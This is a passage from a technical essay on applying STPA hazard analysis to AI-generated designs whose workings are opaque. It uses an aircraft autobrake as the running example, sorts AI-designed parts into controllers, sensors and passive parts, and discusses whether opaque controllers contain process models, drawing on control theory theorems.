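# STPA with components whose internal process models are unknown

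## How STPA works and what a process model is

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a hazard analysis method for working out how a system could injure people or destroy something of value, preferably before anyone has built it. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began developing it in the early 2000s, and engineers now use it on aircraft, cars, weapons and medical devices. Most older methods direct the analyst to parts that can break, while STPA directs the analyst to failures of control. The analyst often finds that a controller, human or machine, acted on a wrong picture of the thing it controls. A controller's picture of what it controls is called its process model.

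To find such an error in advance, the analyst needs some idea of what the process model contains. The analyst can use manuals, training records and interviews for pilots and plant operators, and source code for ordinary software. There may be no comparable information for an AI-generated design, which can perform well in every test even though the engineers who review it cannot trace how it works. How much of STPA can be used on such a component depends on what each step requires the analyst to know.

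### Safety as a control problem

Engineers first developed hazard analysis for electromechanical equipment. Fault tree analysis (FTA), which Bell Labs developed in the early 1960s for the Minuteman missile, starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of events that could produce it. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the ways each component can fail and works forwards to the consequences. Both treat an accident as a chain of failures. In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) list the assumptions behind this approach: the parts operate independently, they behave the same when tested alone as in the whole system, no feedback loops connect them, and analysts can study their interactions one pair at a time. Relays and valves fit these assumptions closely enough, but software does not. It does not wear out or break at random, but it can carry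 out its developers' instructions in situations they never considered.

STPA is based on STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which Leveson developed to replace the view of accidents as chains of failures. STAMP treats safety as a property of the whole system, maintained by controls that keep the system's behaviour within limits, such as a minimum distance between aircraft or a maximum pressure in a well. In STAMP, an accident means that control over one of these limits was inadequate. Controls include redundant parts, interlocks, maintenance procedures, regulation and insurance. A broken component is only one of many possible causes of an accident.

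The usual illustration is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. Engines slowed the craft for the last part of its descent, and its software had to switch them off the moment a leg touched the ground, or the lander might tip over. Sensors in the legs detected contact, but they also gave a short false signal when the legs unfolded about 1,500 metres up, and the software stored that signal as a touchdown. At 40 metres, when the software was set to start acting on touchdown readings, it used the stored signal and shut the engines down at once. The lander fell the rest of the way and hit the surface at about 80 kilometres an hour. No data came back from the descent, so investigators reconstructed this sequence from the software and from tests on the legs, and judged it the most probable cause.

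*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) concludes that no single component failed, because the legs unfolded as planned, the sensors picked up a vibration within their design range, the signal went to the computer as required, and the computer switched off the engines as specified. This slightly understates the software's part in the accident, because the engineers did have a requirement to ignore premature touchdown signals. But the requirement did not mention the jolt of the unfolding legs, and the programmers did not allow for it. An older method, fault tree analysis, had also identified the danger. A fault tree from the weeks before the landing listed premature triggering of the touchdown sensor, but the reviewers let it pass after the contractor described the software's design and testing to them. STAMP adds a way to locate the error. The sensors worked and the rule "once landed, cut the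 engines" was correct, but the software's record of where the lander was had become wrong.

### The control loop

A controller is a person, an organisation or a device that chooses commands in order to reach a goal. The thing it acts on is the controlled process. Each command is a control action, and the information that returns from the process is feedback. Inside the controller, Leveson and Thomas separate two elements:

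- The process model consists of the controller's beliefs about the process, and about the wider system and the environment where these bear on its choices.
- The control algorithm is the rule that turns those beliefs, together with other inputs, into control actions.

Feedback updates the process model, which the control algorithm uses to select a control action. The action changes the process, and the next round of feedback reflects that change.

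"Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply that a machine thinks. A person's process model is called a mental model. In software, according to Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), the process model may consist of the variables that the algorithm uses to decide on control actions. On the lander, the fatal belief was a stored true-or-false value. Beliefs can also be about something other than the current state of the process. Leveson and Thomas include predictions, assumptions about whether an earlier command took effect, and the tuning constants of an industrial regulator, which amount to beliefs about how the process will respond.

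Separating a controller's rule from its process model matters for repairs, because either one can be at fault. The lander's software applied a sound rule to a false process model, so rewriting the rule would not have fixed the problem. The correction for NASA's next lander was a step that reset the stored value.

Thomas gives a more general reason for putting a model inside the controller. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby set four conditions for controlling anything: the controller must have a goal, be able to affect the system, be able to determine the system's state, and have a model of the system. According to Thomas, accidents happen when one of these conditions no longer holds.

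### Four steps, on an aircraft's wheel brakes

Leveson and Thomas demonstrate the method on the wheel brakes of a commercial aircraft. A computer called the Brake System Control Unit (BSCU) sits between the pilots and the brakes. It passes on the pilots' manual braking, prevents skids, and has an automatic mode called the autobrake. Once the crew has armed the autobrake, it applies the brakes after a landing or an abandoned take-off without anyone pressing a pedal.

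Step one fixes the purpose of the analysis. Its input is whatever the stakeholders refuse to accept, and its output is a short list of losses, hazards and constraints. A loss is an unacceptable outcome, such as death, injury or damage to the aircraft. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under some worst-case environmental conditions. The distinction keeps the analysis on things that designers can influence: they may have no say over what stands beside a runway, but they can do something about an aircraft that "comes too close to other objects on the ground", which is hazard H-4 in the handbook. "Brake failure" would not qualify, because it names a component and therefore a cause. Leveson and Thomas split H-4 into ten narrower hazards, and two of them matter most for the autobrake:

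- H-4.1: the aircraft decelerates too little on landing, in a rejected take-off or while taxiing.
- H-4.3: the aircraft decelerates after V1 during take-off. V1 is the decision speed, beyond which the crew is committed to flying because too little runway may remain to stop.

Hard braking prevents H-4.1 but causes H-4.3, so an autobrake is safe only if it reliably behaves differently during landing and take-off. Inverting each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, for example, that the aircraft must not decelerate after V1.

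In step two, the analyst turns these constraints into a control structure, a diagram of the system as feedback loops that shows what each controller commands and what feedback it receives. The flight crew, at the top, can brake by hand, arm or disarm the autobrake, and switch off the BSCU. The BSCU, below the crew, sends brake commands to the physical brakes at the bottom. The diagram is functional, so an arrow represents information regardless of the wire or radio link that carries it, and the analyst does not assume that the recipient will obey. The analyst then assigns responsibilities to each controller, works out what information it would need to meet them, and looks for feedback that could supply it. Leveson and Thomas derive the following for the BSCU.

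| Responsibility of the BSCU | What the process model must contain | Feedback that could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| Apply the brakes when the flight crew requests it | The crew is requesting braking | Brake pedal |
| Pulse the brakes in a skid | The aircraft is skidding | Wheel speeds; inertial reference unit, which senses the aircraft's own motion |
| Brake automatically on landing or rejected take-off | The aircraft has landed; the crew has rejected the take-off | Weight-on-wheels switches; throttle lever angle |

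The middle column gives the required process model, which is the information a controller would need to meet its responsibilities, whether or not it actually has that information. Leveson and Thomas derive this model from the responsibilities alone, so an analyst can write it without examining a BSCU, which may not exist yet at this stage of a project. The process model in an actual BSCU may lack some of this information or derive it from the wrong signal.

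Step three takes every control action in the diagram and produces a list of unsafe control actions (UCAs). A UCA is a control action, or its absence, that leads to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. There are four ways for this to happen:

- the controller does not give the command when safety requires it;
- it gives the command when it should not;
- it gives the command too early, too late or in the wrong order;
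- the command stops too soon or goes on too long.

If the armed autobrake gives no brake command during the landing roll, this can lead to H-4.1. If it commands braking during a normal take-off, this can lead to H-4.3. The context in a UCA, such as "during the landing roll" or "during a normal take-off", is always the actual state of affairs, not what the controller believes it to be. Inverting each UCA gives a controller constraint, for example that the autobrake must not command braking during a normal take-off. STPA is a worst-case analysis, so a UCA stays on the list even if the pilots could probably notice it and intervene in time.

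In step four, the analyst adds sensors and actuators to the diagram and writes loss scenarios, which explain how a UCA could occur or how a correct command could go unexecuted, for example because an actuator fails. A UCA may result from a hardware fault, the control algorithm, a command from another controller, or the process model. The scenarios then inform new requirements, design changes and test plans. In one of the handbook's examples of a process model error, an aircraft has just landed with the autobrake armed. While the anti-skid function is operating, the wheel-speed signal drops to zero for a moment. The BSCU's process model then wrongly indicates that the aircraft has stopped, so the BSCU gives no brake command and the aircraft keeps rolling too fast.

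Leveson and Thomas describe an accident involving errors of this type, which happened when a Tupolev landed in Moscow in 2012. The landing was soft and in a crosswind, so the weight-on-wheels switches did not detect the touchdown. The aircraft's protective logic blocks the thrust reversers in flight and therefore kept them shut. The pilots expected the reversers to open as they always had and applied high engine power to stop sooner. The engines pushed the aircraft forward, and it ran into a highway embankment. Both process models were wrong, since the automation treated the aircraft as airborne and the crew believed the reversers were open.

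### Standing and evidence

STPA now has a formal standard, SAE International's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), also known as J3307. It sets out the terms, the steps and the documents that an analysis must deliver, and companies may use it to show compliance with a contract or a regulation. Vernacchia, who chaired the task force behind it, reports in *The First Cross-Industry STPA Standard* (2025) that practitioners from more than 47 companies worked on it over five years. The standard keeps STPA's four steps, and a companion document, J3187, covers how to carry them out. According to a list from MIT (2024), guidance for digital controls in nuclear power stations and a standard for connected medical devices also name STPA. Leveson reports that STPA is widely used in aviation, defence and the car industry, but less in chemical and other process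 plants, where engineers usually rely on HAZOP (hazard and operability study), a search for deviations from intended operation.

The evidence that STPA finds more causes of accidents than other methods is thinner than this spread might suggest. In 2018 Leveson and Thomas wrote that in all the evaluations STPA had found every cause that the older methods found, and many more. In 2026 Leveson wrote that very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP exist, and that the published ones often compared HAZOP experts with STPA beginners. The comparison she rates highest, by Jamal and colleagues in 2022, concerned a carbon dioxide removal unit at a fertiliser plant. An expert HAZOP team had recommended 436 actions before the unit went into operation, but had missed a gap in the valve logic that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An expert STPA team that did not know about the fire identified its causes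 and the corrective actions, with less than half the people and less than half the time. The result is impressive, but it comes from a single plant, and the comparison could not have favoured HAZOP on this flaw because the HAZOP team had already missed it.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, ran a smaller test with better controls. In late 2014 they split 21 students at the University of Stuttgart into three groups of seven and gave them three systems to analyse: a train door controller, a car's anti-lock brakes, and the device that warns pilots of a collision with another aircraft. Each group used STPA, FTA and FMEA once, on a different system each time, with two hours for the task. The researchers counted the software safety requirements each group wrote and the different types among them.

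| Technique | Mean share of all requirements reported | Mean share of requirement types | Mean time in minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 |
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 |

STPA yielded more requirements than either rival and took longer, and both differences were statistically significant. The students found the three techniques about equally easy to understand and use. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call the measure of requirements found "recall", but the three means add up to 100 per cent, so each is a technique's share of what the students wrote down, and the measure leaves out dangers that everybody overlooked. The results for each technique also come from only three group reports. The STPA groups used nearly all of their two hours and might have found more with a longer session. The experiment is reasonable evidence that beginners find more requirements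 with STPA than with a fault tree, but weak evidence about professionals.

The analysts in both studies had design information. The students received functional and design documents for each system, and the STPA team at the fertiliser plant could ask questions about the design as they arose. So neither comparison tested how well STPA works when a controller's workings are hidden from the analysts.

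### An autobrake controller that nobody can trace

Suppose that an AI system designed the autobrake controller. As before, the controller takes wheel speeds, weight on wheels and throttle lever angle as inputs and outputs a brake command. In every test the brakes come on after landing and stay off during take-off, but the engineers who review the design cannot trace how it gets from the inputs to the command. A design is opaque when it performs as specified in tests but its reviewers do not understand how it works. Leveson expects AI in process control to worsen the difficulties that operators already have in supervising automation. The opaque autobrake also causes difficulty earlier, for the engineers who have to analyse it before any pilot relies on it.

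Much of the analysis seems unaffected by the opaque design. Weak braking on a short runway is just as dangerous, and the required process model still follows from the responsibilities. The problem is in the wheel-speed scenario, where the analyst had to assume that the BSCU's process model includes whether the aircraft has stopped, that wheel speed updates this information, and that the brake command depends on it. In readable software, these are a variable, an assignment and a condition that an engineer can locate in the code. In the opaque design, there might be no internal quantity that corresponds to "stopped", or there might be one that nobody can locate. The brake command might also depend on a cue that the table does not list for landings, such as a sharp jump in wheel speed that happened to accompany every touchdown in the tests. The brakes would then stay off on the first landing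 without that jump.

An analyst could enter "unknown" for the process model and continue the analysis. That raises the questions of which of the four steps the analyst can still complete, which step stalls, and what engineers can use in place of the missing model. Entering "unknown" also assumes that the AI-generated design is a controller, but some AI-generated designs, such as a structural bracket, issue no control actions.

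## Which AI-generated designs count as controllers

Suppose an AI system also designs the bracket that holds a hydraulic line near the aircraft's wheel brakes. The bracket passes every load test, but nobody can explain why its odd shape is so strong. Listing its process model as "unknown" would still be wrong, because a bracket gives no commands and has no process model. An analyst who did so would look for missing feedback and false readings when the real danger is metal fatigue.

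### Decisions, influence and authority

For Leveson and Thomas, control means making purposeful decisions to achieve goals, and influence alone is not control. A high temperature reading may cause a controller to start a fan, but the reading is feedback, because the sensor is not responsible for keeping anything cool. Pilots who declare an emergency will get a response from air traffic control, but they have no authority over it and do not manage the airspace. A controller has authority and is responsible for a goal. It usually also supervises what it commands, monitoring it and intervening when the goal is at risk.

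Leveson and Thomas count a thermostat as a controller, so a controller can be "purposeful" in a weaker sense than the word suggests. Someone else chose the temperature range, but the thermostat compares the room's temperature with that range and selects heating or cooling accordingly. To count as a controller, a device must itself select among commands according to the state of the thing it controls. Its designer's purpose is not enough, since a bracket's designer has a purpose too. A thermostat's process model can be very small. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson describes one that contains little more than the current temperature and the set point.

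The same book separates controllers from controls, many of which involve no controller. Passive controls, such as fences and containment vessels, work by their presence. Another passive control is the weight in old railway signals that pulled the arm to "stop" if the cable broke. An active control has to detect a condition, measure it, interpret the measurement and respond before harm occurs. Leveson compares two ways of protecting people from a high-power outlet behind a door. In the passive version, the circuit runs through the door, so opening the door cuts the power. The active version needs a sensor on the door and a controller to send the cut-off command, and each adds ways to fail. An AI-generated part can therefore be a passive control that is essential to safety without being a controller.

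The line between passive and active controls is less clear in practice. Leveson and Thomas's examples of passive controls include a light curtain that shuts off a robot when someone comes near. But the curtain detects a condition and reacts to it, which is close to their own description of an active control. A more workable test is whether the device selects its output from information about a condition or reacts to the condition itself. A fusible plug in a boiler melts because it is hot. It may be badly made, but it cannot act on a false reading. A light curtain reacts to a broken beam, which is meant to indicate a person but could have another cause, such as a drifting sheet of plastic. By this test the light curtain is a very simple controller, and the analyst can usefully ask what would make it respond wrongly.

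### Passive designs

Radio-frequency chips contain passive metal structures that filter signals, divide them, or match one circuit to the next. Designers traditionally build these from textbook templates. In a newer approach, the designer specifies the behaviour, and an optimisation program arranges small metal tiles on a grid until the pattern produces it. The program is often a genetic algorithm, which varies and recombines the best candidates so far. The finished pattern looks like a QR code. *Can Language Models See the Circuit in Pixelated RFIC Passives?* (Zhou and Sengupta, 2026) reports that engineers know these structures work but have hardly studied how, and that they have no established method for finding the fault when performance shifts after manufacture.

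Zhou and Sengupta gave such layouts as text to a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, with all its tools switched off, and asked for an equivalent circuit showing which metal acts as a capacitor, which acts as an inductor and how they connect. The model got the connections right in all 22 layouts, but its numerical estimates were less accurate. For the layouts from the genetic algorithm, it estimated the frequencies of response features about 16% too low, and it misjudged the intended frequency of all five designs meant for 40 gigahertz. It then worked on seven layouts that had missed their specifications, limited to five simulations and twelve changed tiles. It improved all seven and brought five within specification.

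A correct equivalent circuit fully explains a layout's behaviour in physical terms, so there is no belief left to find. The layout has no process model, even though its working principle may be unknown. *Multi-Solution Inverse Design of Pixelated Patch Antennas Using an Autoregressive Transformer* (Yun, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes antennas generated with the type of neural network used in language models. These antennas have no process model either.

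A passive part's place in the diagram depends on the loop it serves. If the aircraft sent wheel speeds to the brake computer (the BSCU) by radio, an AI-generated antenna for that link would be on the feedback path, and the analyst would consider speeds that arrive late, garbled or not at all. If it carried the brake command instead, it would be on the control path between the BSCU and the brakes.

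Optical instruments count as sensors. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023) searched for better ways to detect gravitational waves, the faint distortions of space produced by merging black holes. Existing detectors compare laser light from arms several kilometres long. The researchers built a grid of mirrors and beam splitters that becomes a different instrument with each choice of settings. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 settings. After about 1.5 million processor-hours, the search found 50 layouts that beat the planned LIGO Voyager detector in simulation, even when the researchers tuned Voyager for the same task. One layout replaces Voyager's single 152-watt laser with two 36-watt lasers that feed the arms from the side.

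The researchers then worked out the principles behind several of the layouts, so a design can be opaque when it is discovered and well understood later. Its place in the diagram stays the same because it turns a physical effect into a signal whether or not anyone understands how. A working detector would also need active systems to hold its mirrors in position, which the analyst would draw as controllers, separate from the optical layout.

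The training method is not a reliable way to tell whether a design is a controller. In *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks*, Lanchares, Mornas and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and reward, to choose the length and orientation of detectors in a fictional network. The result was a sensor design, although engineers usually associate reinforcement learning with controllers. The learned program would no longer be used once construction began.

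### Hazards without beliefs

A passive design can still cause an accident, and STPA has a place for it in step four. Suppose an AI system designed the hydraulic valve that applies the wheel brakes. Leveson and Thomas's scenarios for actuators and controlled processes fit it without change:

- The BSCU sends the brake command after landing, and the valve does not move.
- The valve moves too slowly, and the aircraft decelerates too little.
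- The BSCU sends no command, but the valve fails and the brakes come on during take-off.

All three describe an improper response to a command, or to the lack of one. Engineers can assess them without a process model of the valve, by measuring how much pressure it delivers, how fast, at what temperatures and after how many cycles. If the AI-generated part is a sensor, they need to know what its signal tracks. A working wheel-speed sensor can still give a misleading signal, as in the anti-skid scenario. Leveson describes valve indicators, at Three Mile Island and elsewhere, that showed that power had reached the valve but not whether the valve had moved.

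Tests also have to cover more conditions when nobody knows why the valve works, because nobody can then predict with much confidence how a small casting error or a year of wear will affect it. Simulation does not remove the need for these tests. *Simulator-Refined Diffusion for Radio-Frequency Inverse Design* (2026) presents an AI method for laying out radio-frequency circuit boards. Its ethics statement warns that simulation error remains and that the method is not sufficient validation for safety-critical use, which requires physical testing and review by specialists.

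Some dangers of a passive part do not appear in the control structure. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that the diagram typically omits purely physical or geometric relationships, such as how close two components are or how a fire spreads. If the AI-generated bracket holds the hydraulic line too close to a hot brake, leaking fluid could catch fire. The diagram has an arrow from the BSCU to the brakes but none for the heat passing from the brake to the line, because that heat is neither a command nor feedback. Similarly, a pixelated chip layout could disturb an adjacent circuit even though the two exchange no intended signal.

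Step four partly fills the gap because it covers external disturbances to the controlled process, so an analyst who already suspects the bracket can enter the fire there. But nothing in the diagram would prompt that suspicion. Aviation engineers use a separate method, zonal safety analysis, to inspect each area of the aircraft for parts that could damage others nearby. This inspection matters more than usual for an AI-generated part, because an optimiser applies only the distances in its specification, whereas a human designer may have kept the line away from the brake out of habit.

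### Designs that give commands

AI systems also generate control laws, the rules that turn measurements into commands. In *Code Evolution for Control* (2026), a language model proposed and revised short programs for landing a simulated spacecraft on the Moon, and an evolutionary search kept the ones that scored best. The resulting 59-line program landed successfully in 70% of attempts, compared with 60% for a neural network trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, but the program had a lower average score. Although its rules are fixed, the program is a controller because its commands depend on the lander's state. It isn't opaque, because it is short enough for an engineer to read. But being readable doesn't make it safe, and it failed in 30% of attempts.

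*Code Evolution for Control* uses a language model to write the rule that controls the lander, but the model takes no part in the flight. Similarly, the language model in *EvoSignal* (2026) helps to evolve programs for traffic lights but does not help run them. Leveson draws separate control structures for a system's development and its operation. An AI system that only generates designs belongs in the development structure, along with the reviewer who approves them, because it gives no commands during operation.

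A learned policy is harder to interpret because it is usually a neural network that maps observations straight to actions, and what it learned in training is stored in a large set of numbers. *LeLaR* (2025) describes a policy trained entirely in simulation to turn the small satellite InnoCube to a required direction and hold it there. In orbit, it commanded the torques of the reaction wheels, which are flywheels whose changes of speed turn the satellite the other way. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* (2026), a review of the field, the policy came within one degree on every axis in all seven trials, while the satellite's conventional controller did so in three of seven. Seven trials are few, and the developers offered the comparison only as context. The policy is a controller because it has a goal, receives information about the satellite's orientation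 and selects commands. This classification doesn't depend on how well it performs or whether its network contains anything that amounts to beliefs.

Some designs mix the two approaches. In one system described in the spacecraft review, a conventional controller rejects disturbances and a learned component compensates for the remaining uncertainty. An analyst can draw the pair as one controller at first and split it later if the learned component can change the command enough to cause a hazard. According to the review, many trained policies stay fixed in operation, but some keep learning. Both kinds count as controllers, but an analysis of a policy that keeps learning may go out of date even if nobody changes the design.

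AI-written software can be opaque in a different way, because an engineer may be able to read every line and still not understand how the whole program works. Human-written software already had this problem in 2012, when Leveson wrote that the complexity of designs was reaching and exceeding the limits of what people can manage intellectually. It is hard to find a documented example of an AI-written controller that is too complex for its reviewers to understand. The closest is probably *LEMCA* (2026), in which a language model searches for control architectures written as Python programs. The search covers the controller's modes, the sensor configurations and the rules for switching between modes. These programs are meant to be interpretable, so *LEMCA* shows how AI could come to write overly complex controllers but is not an example of one.

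It does show how much of the diagram one generated design can occupy, because the search also chooses sensor configurations, so the AI system settles some of the feedback paths as well as the controller's rule. The BSCU raises a similar problem. Leveson and Thomas find two controllers inside it, the autobrake and a hydraulic controller that operates the valves. A human team would normally keep them in separate modules. If an AI-written program of a million lines merged them, the analyst could still draw a single box with the responsibilities of both. That box would still be a controller, though the program's size would make it harder to examine.

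The opaque autobrake clearly meets the test for a controller, because it has a responsibility, receives feedback and selects a brake command accordingly. An engineer can establish all of this from the specification and the wiring. The proposal is to treat an opaque design as a controller with an unknown process model. Its first claim, that the design is a controller, is therefore true of the autobrake but not of the bracket, the antenna or the valve.

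### The same design in different roles

Whether an opaque design counts as a controller can depend on how it is connected to the rest of the system. If engineers use the design only to detect touchdown and let an ordinary BSCU decide when to brake, the design is a sensor. The BSCU's process model is then a readable variable, "landed", but how the sensor determines its value is unknown. If the engineers instead connect the design to a cockpit light that advises the crew to brake, its output is feedback to the pilots, who decide whether to brake.

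Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) faced this problem in *From Silos to Systems*, when they applied STPA to three AI systems. One was a Dutch project to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies before their doctors suspect it. The model uses linear regression, a simple machine learning method. Its alert is feedback if doctors may ignore it, but Rismani and colleagues treat the same alert, produced by the same calculation, as a control action if the hospital requires doctors to act on it, because it then constrains their decision. Another of their systems, a reinforcement learning program that sets insulin doses for people with diabetes, is clearly a controller because it acts through a pump without a person in between. The researchers draw both the program and the pump as controllers.

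The mandatory alert counts as a controller because the doctor has to order the test in response. Air traffic control must also respond when a pilot declares an emergency, but the pilot is not a controller, because air traffic control still decides what to do. Similarly, if the rule only required the doctor to look at the baby, the doctor would still decide whether to order the test, and the alert would be closer to feedback. The mandate comes from the hospital, so a complete diagram would also show the hospital's management above the alert system.

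Leveson and Thomas do not worry much about such borderline cases. An analyst who draws a control action as feedback will not examine it in step three, but will ask in step four what happens when that feedback is missing or late, and should arrive at the same scenario. This seems right for the sepsis alert, but it is less reassuring when someone mistakes a controller for a passive part. An analyst who drew the opaque autobrake as an actuator would ask whether it responds properly to the crew's commands, and might never ask in which situations it starts braking by itself. When the role is in doubt, it is safer to draw the component as a controller, since a mistake then adds some unnecessary work but leaves fewer questions unasked.

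| AI-generated design | Place in the diagram | What the analyst examines |
|---|---|---|
| Passive part that carries out commands, such as a valve | Actuator or controlled process | Missing, inadequate or uncommanded response |
| Passive part that detects something, such as an optical instrument | Sensor | Missing, late or misleading feedback |
| Passive part that carries signals, such as an antenna or chip layout | Control path or feedback path, depending on the signal | Lost, late or corrupted signals |
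| Structural part, such as a bracket | Part of the controlled process, if it appears at all | Physical failure; proximity and fire need a separate analysis |
| Fixed control law found by search | Controller | Unsafe control actions, with a rule that engineers can often read |
| Learned policy | Controller | Unsafe control actions, with a rule that engineers cannot read directly |
| AI-written control software too large to follow | One controller, or several if engineers can separate its functions | Unsafe control actions for each responsibility |
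| Estimate or alert that the recipient may ignore | Sensor or other source of feedback | Missing, late or misleading feedback |
| Alert that the recipient must obey | Controller above the recipient | Unsafe control actions, including false and missing alerts |
| AI system that only generates designs | Controller in the development structure, outside the operating diagram | The designs it produces and the checks on them |

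## Whether an opaque controller contains a process model

The opaque autobrake is a controller, but it may or may not have a process model. Leveson and Thomas draw one inside every controller, and for an ordinary brake computer (BSCU) they can fill it with entries such as "aircraft landed". An analyst who writes "unknown" there for the AI-generated autobrake could mean that a process model exists but nobody has documented it, that one exists but nobody can read it, or that nothing in the device functions as one.

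### Three meanings of "unknown"

An undocumented process model is the easiest case to deal with. Suppose a supplier wrote the autobrake's software by hand twenty years ago and has since lost the design notes. The code contains a variable with an uninformative name that the program sets at touchdown and checks before it brakes. Engineers can find that variable if they study the code for long enough.

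A process model that exists but can't be read is harder to analyze. A neural network trained to work the brakes might contain some combination of internal values that is high when the aircraft is on the ground and low when it is in the air, and the brake command might depend on that combination. The question of what would make the network register a landing wrongly then has a definite answer, but nobody knows where in the network to look for it.

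A controller may also have no process model. It might multiply wheel speed, weight on wheels and throttle angle by fixed numbers, add the results, and brake whenever the sum exceeds a limit. No step in this calculation represents "landed" or "stopped". If the wheel-speed signal drops to zero during a skid, the sum may fall below the limit and release the brakes, so the danger in the handbook's anti-skid scenario remains. But saying "the autobrake believes the aircraft has stopped" would only redescribe the missing brake command without explaining it.

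### Tuning constants as beliefs

Because Leveson and Thomas count even an industrial regulator's tuning constants as beliefs, a controller without a process model would be hard to find. Their example is the PID controller, named after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. It works from the error e, which is the gap between the wanted value and the measured one:

command = K₁ × e + K₂ × (running total of e) + K₃ × (rate of change of e)

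Engineers choose the constants K₁, K₂ and K₃, called gains, to suit the process. If the gains do not suit it, the loop may become unstable and the controller may give unsafe commands.

Suppose the autobrake also has to hold a chosen deceleration, and an engineer tunes its gains for a heavy aircraft. On a light one, the same brake pressure has more effect, so the controller may overshoot and the braking may surge. The belief about weight was the engineer's. Although it seems fair to say that the controller assumed a heavy aircraft, nothing in its gains refers to weight. The same values could suit a lighter aircraft with weaker brakes, and nobody could tell from the numbers which aircraft the engineer had in mind.

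If "belief" covers any constant that suits some processes and not others, the analyst learns almost nothing about what is inside a device from knowing it has beliefs. Even an AI-generated bracket has beliefs by this definition, because its thickness suits some loads and not others. The definition is still useful as a prompt to ask which aircraft a given tuning would be dangerous for. The analyst can find that out by testing, whether or not the design is readable.

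The scenarios in STPA's fourth step need a process model in a narrower sense, meaning a quantity inside the controller that is updated by feedback, corresponds to some condition outside, and affects the command. Even a PID controller has a small process model in this sense, which is the running total of the error. Its gains do not qualify, because feedback never changes them. On a runway that slopes downhill, the total grows until the command is just strong enough to hold the chosen deceleration, so its final value reflects how steep the slope is. The total can also be wrong. On ice the aircraft may be unable to reach the chosen deceleration, so the error persists and the total keeps growing, which engineers call integral windup. When the wheels then reach dry tarmac, the controller brakes much too hard.

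### The good regulator theorem

If good control required a model, engineers could conclude from the autobrake's test results that it has one. Several theorems seem to show that good control does require a model, but "model" has a different meaning in each. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes similar confusion over the term "world model", which researchers apply to learned simulators and video generators, and notes that even a policy can be considered an implicit world model.

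Conant and Ashby (1970) proved the oldest of these theorems in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. Thomas cites Ashby's conditions for control to explain why STPA puts a model inside the controller. Conant and Ashby consider a system in which events s occur with fixed probabilities. A regulator answers each event with a response r, possibly chosen at random, and the event and response together determine an outcome z. They call a regulator optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcomes, a measure of variation that is zero when the outcome is always the same. They prove that in the simplest optimal regulator, the response is a function of the event, r = h(s).

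To prove this, suppose that for some event the regulator sometimes responds with r₁ and sometimes with r₂, and that these lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability from one response to the other, in the right direction, makes the distribution of outcomes more uneven and lowers its entropy, so the regulator was not optimal. In an optimal regulator, therefore, all the responses to a given event produce the same outcome. The designer can keep one response for each event and drop the rest, which leaves a function from events to responses.

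The theorem's weak point is calling this function a model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the function may assign the same response to every event, and they do not accept a deterministic policy as meaningful evidence of a model. A table that lists "brake" or "do not brake" for each combination of sensor readings would satisfy the theorem without any entry for "landed". Conant and Ashby themselves point out that an unnecessarily complex regulator can be equally successful without being a model, and there is no reason to expect an AI-generated design to be the simplest possible. Their measure of success also rewards uniform outcomes, so a brake controller that made every landing end in an identical overrun would get a perfect score. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) sets the theorem aside for neural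 networks, partly because its premises are very unlikely to hold in real settings.

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, repaired the theorem by changing what "model" means. They pair each state of the controller with a state of its environment. The controller is a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable pairs that the combined system never leaves once it enters. For each state of the controller, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it within that set, and treat the list as what the controller believes. Virgo and colleagues prove that these beliefs always update consistently as feedback arrives. The proof covers deterministic systems that move in discrete steps, and it does not require the controller to be simple or to see its whole environment.

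For the autobrake, this means that if the internal state "commanding the brakes" occurs only with a landing or an abandoned take-off, an observer may treat that state as the belief that one of the two has happened. But the attributed belief depends partly on the observer, and one who picks a different set of acceptable pairs will attribute different beliefs. Some of the resulting models are also trivial. A doorstop does its job in a single state, so by the theorem it has a "belief" that never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The theorem implies that every successful controller has a model, but it does not show whether the autobrake is more like the doorstop or the detective. It also assumes that the controller succeeds, whereas a hazard analyst wants to know what happens when the aircraft leaves the acceptable set.

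### The internal model principle

In 1976, Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published a stricter result from control engineering, the internal model principle. It applies to linear systems in which a signal generator with known dynamics produces both the disturbances and the values that the controller has to track. If the controller acts on the measured error and has to bring it to exactly zero, even if the properties of the process change slightly, then it must contain a copy of the generator's dynamics.

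Once the error is zero, the controller receives no input but must keep producing the signal that cancels the disturbance, so it has to generate that signal by itself. If the disturbance is constant, the controller needs an integrator, such as the running total in a PID controller, which holds its value when nothing comes in. If the disturbance is a sine wave, it needs an oscillator of the same frequency.

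Braking on a sloping runway shows the difference between a purely proportional controller and one with an integrator. Suppose the target deceleration is 3 m/s², the slope reduces deceleration by 0.5 m/s², and the brakes deliver exactly the deceleration commanded. A proportional controller with a gain of 9 settles at an error of (3 + 0.5) / (1 + 9) = 0.35 m/s², because its command is zero when the error is zero. A controller with an integrator settles only when the error is zero, and then holds the command at 3.5 m/s².

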